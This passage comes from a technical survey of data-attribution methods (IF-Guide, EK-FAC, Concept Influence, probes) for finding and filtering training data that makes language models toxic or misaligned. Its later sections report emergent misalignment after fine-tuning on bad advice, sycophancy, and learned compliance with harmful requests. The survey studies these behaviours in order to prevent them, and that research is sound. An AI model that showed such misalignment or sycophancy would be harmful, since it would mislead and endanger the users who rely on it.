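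Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose by 21%, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%. Training on half as much text probably caused some of this decline in performance. The experiment did not include a run with a random half removed, which would have shown how much.

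A document's influence is the sum of its tokens' influences, which helps to explain the failure. Suppose a document of 2,048 tokens contains 20 toxic ones that score 5 each, while the other 2,028 score −0.05 on average. The total is about −1. A harmless document of the same length whose tokens all score 0.02 has a total of about 41, so the researchers would remove the harmless document first. Removing the toxic document would also discard its 2,028 useful tokens.

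IF-Guide, the method they developed, therefore works on tokens:

1. Average the gradients of the toxic completions, do the same for a set of harmless ones, and subtract. This cancels influence on things that all text has in common, such as punctuation and the word "the".
2. Score each training token $j$ separately, using its own loss $\ell_j$ and the EK-FAC approximation $\tilde H$:

$$S_j = -(\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top \tilde H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_j .$$

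3. Mark the top 1% of tokens, and rank the documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score. An isolated high score in a harmless document is often a mistake.
4. Go down the ranking and select the marked tokens, with a one-token window around each, until the selection $T$ contains 2% of the corpus.
5. Train a new model to minimise

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j + \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_j ,$$

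where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives token $j$. The first sum is the usual training loss. The second makes the model less likely to produce the selected tokens. The standard setting is $\lambda = 1$.

Coalson and colleagues trained four models of up to about a billion parameters this way. They had each model complete every prompt 25 times and recorded the highest toxicity score for each prompt. The average of these scores fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. The share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4, for example from 59% to 6.5% for Pythia-1B.

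#### How much the smaller unit contributed

Coalson and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on Pythia-410M. Toxicity in the table is the average highest score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Treatment | Toxicity | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.571 | 20.8 | 47.6% |
| Replace documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 0.356 | 20.6 | 46.4% |
| Penalise whole sequences that the classifier flags | 0.272 | 88.4 | 16.9% |
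| Penalise tokens with the highest ordinary influence scores | 0.445 | 21.0 | 48.1% |
| Skip IF-Guide's tokens ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.301 | 20.8 | 48.2% |
| Penalise IF-Guide's tokens ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.135 | 21.9 | 46.2% |

Skipping 2% of the tokens lowered toxicity by 47% with no loss of fluency, a larger reduction than removing half the documents achieved on the smaller model. Working with tokens also made it possible to use the penalty, which ruined the model when applied to whole sequences. When the tokens were chosen by ordinary influence scores, without the subtraction and the document ranking, toxicity fell by only 22%, even with the penalty.

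The toxicity figures probably overstate the method's effect somewhat, because the same classifier, Detoxify, was used both to choose the queries and to grade the results. When measured with a different classifier, designed to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell by factors of 2.1 to 2.8. IF-Guide still outperformed the other methods tested on this measure, so its effect was not just due to quirks of Detoxify.

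The method is also sensitive to its settings. Toxicity on Pythia-410M was 0.44 with no window around the marked tokens and 0.48 with a two-token window. With $\lambda$ above 1, the models repeated tokens endlessly. Fluency suffered more in larger models, and the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B rose by 29%. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to their small training set. When they applied the penalty to models that had already finished pretraining, including Pythia-12B, perplexity rose by at most 6.5% and toxicity fell by similar factors.

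Reward-augmented decoding, an alternative to IF-Guide, leaves the training data unchanged and uses a second model to steer the output away from toxic words. It lowered Pythia-410M's toxicity to 0.140, almost the same as with IF-Guide, but it slows down every answer and was less effective when the prompt was itself toxic. Combining the two methods lowered toxicity to 0.040.

Tokens selected with one model also worked for others. Two models' selections overlapped by about 45% on average, compared with 2% expected by chance, yet using another model's selection instead of the model's own never changed the resulting toxicity by more than 0.044. Many different selections of toxic tokens apparently work, so the exact ranking matters little here.

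Quirke and colleagues also filtered tokens. In their biosecurity test, removing MAGIC's top tokens raised the loss about 20 times as much as removing random ones. Their control is cleaner than those in the IF-Guide study because they removed the same number of tokens for both models. They averaged the whole evaluation into one query, so MAGIC needed only one backward pass. But they did not test a classifier or any other way of choosing tokens that takes little compute.

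### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Louis Jaburi and others at EleutherAI and elsewhere used Bergson to identify individual training examples that contribute to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. They built the query from answers that a judge model had graded. According to Quirke and colleagues, filtering the data by the resulting influence scores reduced misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, an open-source classifier of harmful content, and sometimes more. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists the paper as a withdrawn ICLR submission.

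*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) points out that classifiers label text by its meaning and don't measure how much it affects training. Two equally harmful answers could affect a model very differently, which is a reason to expect attribution to work better than a classifier.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, a later version of the same project. After they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of the model's answers to 44 unrelated questions were misaligned. They then removed 20% of the examples, using different methods to choose which ones, and retrained 12 times for each method with different random seeds.

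| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% (WildGuard) | about 45% |
| Least harmful 20% (WildGuard) | about 47% |

The random control and repeated runs make this good evidence that the scores reflect a real effect. The intervention is a weak remedy, though, because 40% of the answers were still misaligned. The differences were larger when models were trained on only small parts of the data. Training on the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. The tenths in between mostly fell in the predicted order.

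The comparison put WildGuard at a disadvantage, because every example was harmful and the classifier is designed to separate harmful text from harmless text. When Paulo and colleagues mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, filtering with WildGuard changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with EK-FAC. Influence scores therefore seem most useful for ranking examples that are all bad, since a classifier can be used to find bad examples among good ones.

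Some of the effect may arise because the least influential 20% of examples taught the narrow task less well. Models trained on them also gave bad advice less often within the original subject, just under 80% of the time compared with about 95%.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples were more influential. A judge model rated the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm and other qualities. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate, and choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama worked, but less well than using OLMo's own scores. In IF-Guide, by contrast, another model's selection was almost as good, probably because different models' scores agree more on toxic words than on degrees of bad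 advice.

### Influence on an internal direction

A query based on particular answers can pick up incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that answers a question about revenge with violent advice, but also mentions identity checks and privacy law. For this answer, ordinary influence functions gave high scores to training data about legal terms and tax relief.

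Their alternative starts from a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a concept such as "evil". If $a(x)$ stands for the activations at some layer on an input $x$, the output to explain becomes $v^\top a(x)$ in place of the log-probability of an answer:

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Simpler methods follow from this by successive approximations:

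1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the score becomes $-v^\top J_x J_z^\top \nabla_a L(z)$, where $J_x$ and $J_z$ describe how the activations on each text depend on the parameters.
2. Replace $J_x J_z^\top$ with the identity too, which leaves $-v^\top \nabla_a L(z)$. This measures whether learning the training answer would push the activations towards the concept.
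3. Estimate that push by the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer to the same prompt. This method is called Projection Difference.
4. Leave out the model's own answer, so the score is just $v^\top a(z)$. This is Vector Filter, a simple probe.

The derivation shows how the methods are related but gives little assurance that the simple ones are accurate, because its second step discards everything about how the two texts affect the same weights. The simple methods are much faster, though. For 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds and Projection Difference took 142, while Concept Influence took 1,170 and ordinary influence functions took 1,161. The last two figures exclude the time needed to fit the inverse Hessian.

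Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half bad ones (extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or faulty arithmetic). They removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a judge rate how "evil" the model's answers were. For Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The simple methods were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on arithmetic.

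That lead did not hold everywhere. For sycophancy in the same model, Projection Difference was best on two of the datasets. In Llama-3.1-8B, methods based on a concept direction beat ordinary influence functions, and Vector Filter did well. Most of the benefit may therefore come from using the direction as the target, and the gradients and the Hessian may help mainly when the training data look unrelated to the behaviour.

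Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, also performed best on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When the model was fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest, it scored 67 for following instructions and 0.8 for evil. All of these evil scores are low, so it is hard to distinguish the methods with this test.

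### Behaviours that filtering hardly changed

Rosser and Lee (2026) got the least encouraging results in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They first mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each filtering method, they then removed half of the mixture and retrained on the rest.

| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
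|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Shift in activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0% |

Removing examples with EK-FAC was barely better than removing them at random. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method, but left twice as much misalignment. This result conflicts with that of Paulo and colleagues, who found that EK-FAC worked as well as WildGuard on mixed data. Their queries contrasted well-behaved answers with badly behaved ones, which cancels much of what the answers have in common. This may explain the difference, since a similar subtraction was part of IF-Guide's better token selection.

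Rosser and Lee then studied ordinary behaviors of OLMo 3 after fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 fine-tuning examples and removed the 10% or 25% with the highest scores. None of the methods did reliably better than random removal, except on refusals of harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model tell users any less often that their feelings are valid.

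A second experiment suggests why filtering failed. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits, so they were probably present in the model before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant style that almost any assistant data can bring out. If so, no small group of examples is responsible, and removing the most influential ones leaves many others with the same effect. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against filtering as a remedy than against the scores.

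Refusal seems to depend more on particular examples. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire found something similar in OLMo 2 7B, which learned to comply with certain harmful requests during preference training. Goodfire used a probe instead of influence functions to flag training examples, and removing those examples and retraining made the compliance much less common.

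### Should attribution guide pretraining?

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argued that developers should use attribution to learn which properties of text are useful, rather than to pick documents from a ranking. A ranking applies to one training run. The model may also have little left to learn from the documents that mattered most in that run, while others become useful only after it has learned some prerequisite. Developers can test a property, such as a format or a way of explaining, on other corpora and turn it into a rule that takes little compute and needs no further gradients.

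In the proposed procedure, developers first run attribution and look for what the high-scoring texts have in common. They then change the data in a small trial and check the target ability, related abilities and safety before adopting a rule. Matlin and colleagues expect this to help mainly where ordinary signs of quality are misleading. They cite studies in which training on unfiltered web text gave better results than training on filtered text once the filtered text had been repeated too often.

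The difficult step is finding the right property. Chen, Luo and Pan, in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, came fairly close with the repetitive texts that affected induction heads. Paulo and colleagues had less success, since wrongness and overconfidence explained only part of the influence of bad advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), attribution identified web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. The obvious property, the topic, was therefore not sufficient, and the format or phrasing must have mattered too.

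Even a correctly identified property might not justify the computation needed to find it. Developers already use perplexity filters, which select documents by how well a small model predicts them, and classifiers trained to recognise good text. They can also try a few data mixtures on small models and keep the best. Matlin and colleagues accept that these methods may settle many decisions with less computation. The fine-tuning results partly support this objection, since probes, judges and classifiers often matched or beat EK-FAC at finding harmful examples. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, where it is harder to recognise a useful text by reading it.

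Matlin and colleagues describe a deciding test in which researchers would derive a selection rule from attribution on one corpus, apply it to a new one, and compare the trained model with models trained on data from perplexity filters, classifiers and mixture searches. Every approach would get the same total computation, and discovering the rule would count toward that total. For example, if each approach gets 1,000 GPU-hours and attribution and trial runs use 200, 800 remain for training. A perplexity filter might use 10, leaving 990 for training on more text or trying other mixtures. Their position fails by their own standard if the attribution rule does not outperform the other methods under these conditions.

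The test is strict because it counts all the work of finding a rule against a single run, although a reusable rule is meant to spread that work over many. A developer who expects to use a rule ten times might reasonably count only a tenth of the work against each run. But the rule would then have to remain effective on all ten corpora, which also needs testing.

Nobody appears to have run this comparison. Matlin and colleagues report no experiments. Their main example is IF-Guide, but its tests used only one sample of OpenWebText and did not include a low-compute classifier for individual tokens. The tests also did not match total computation across methods, and doing so could have changed the result. Scoring the billion tokens took 145 hours on an H100 GPU with Llama-3.2-1B, or 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and other shortcuts. Training a billion-parameter model on the study's four billion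 tokens probably takes around 20 hours on the same GPU. Even with the shortcuts, a baseline given the same total computation could therefore have trained for about a third longer.
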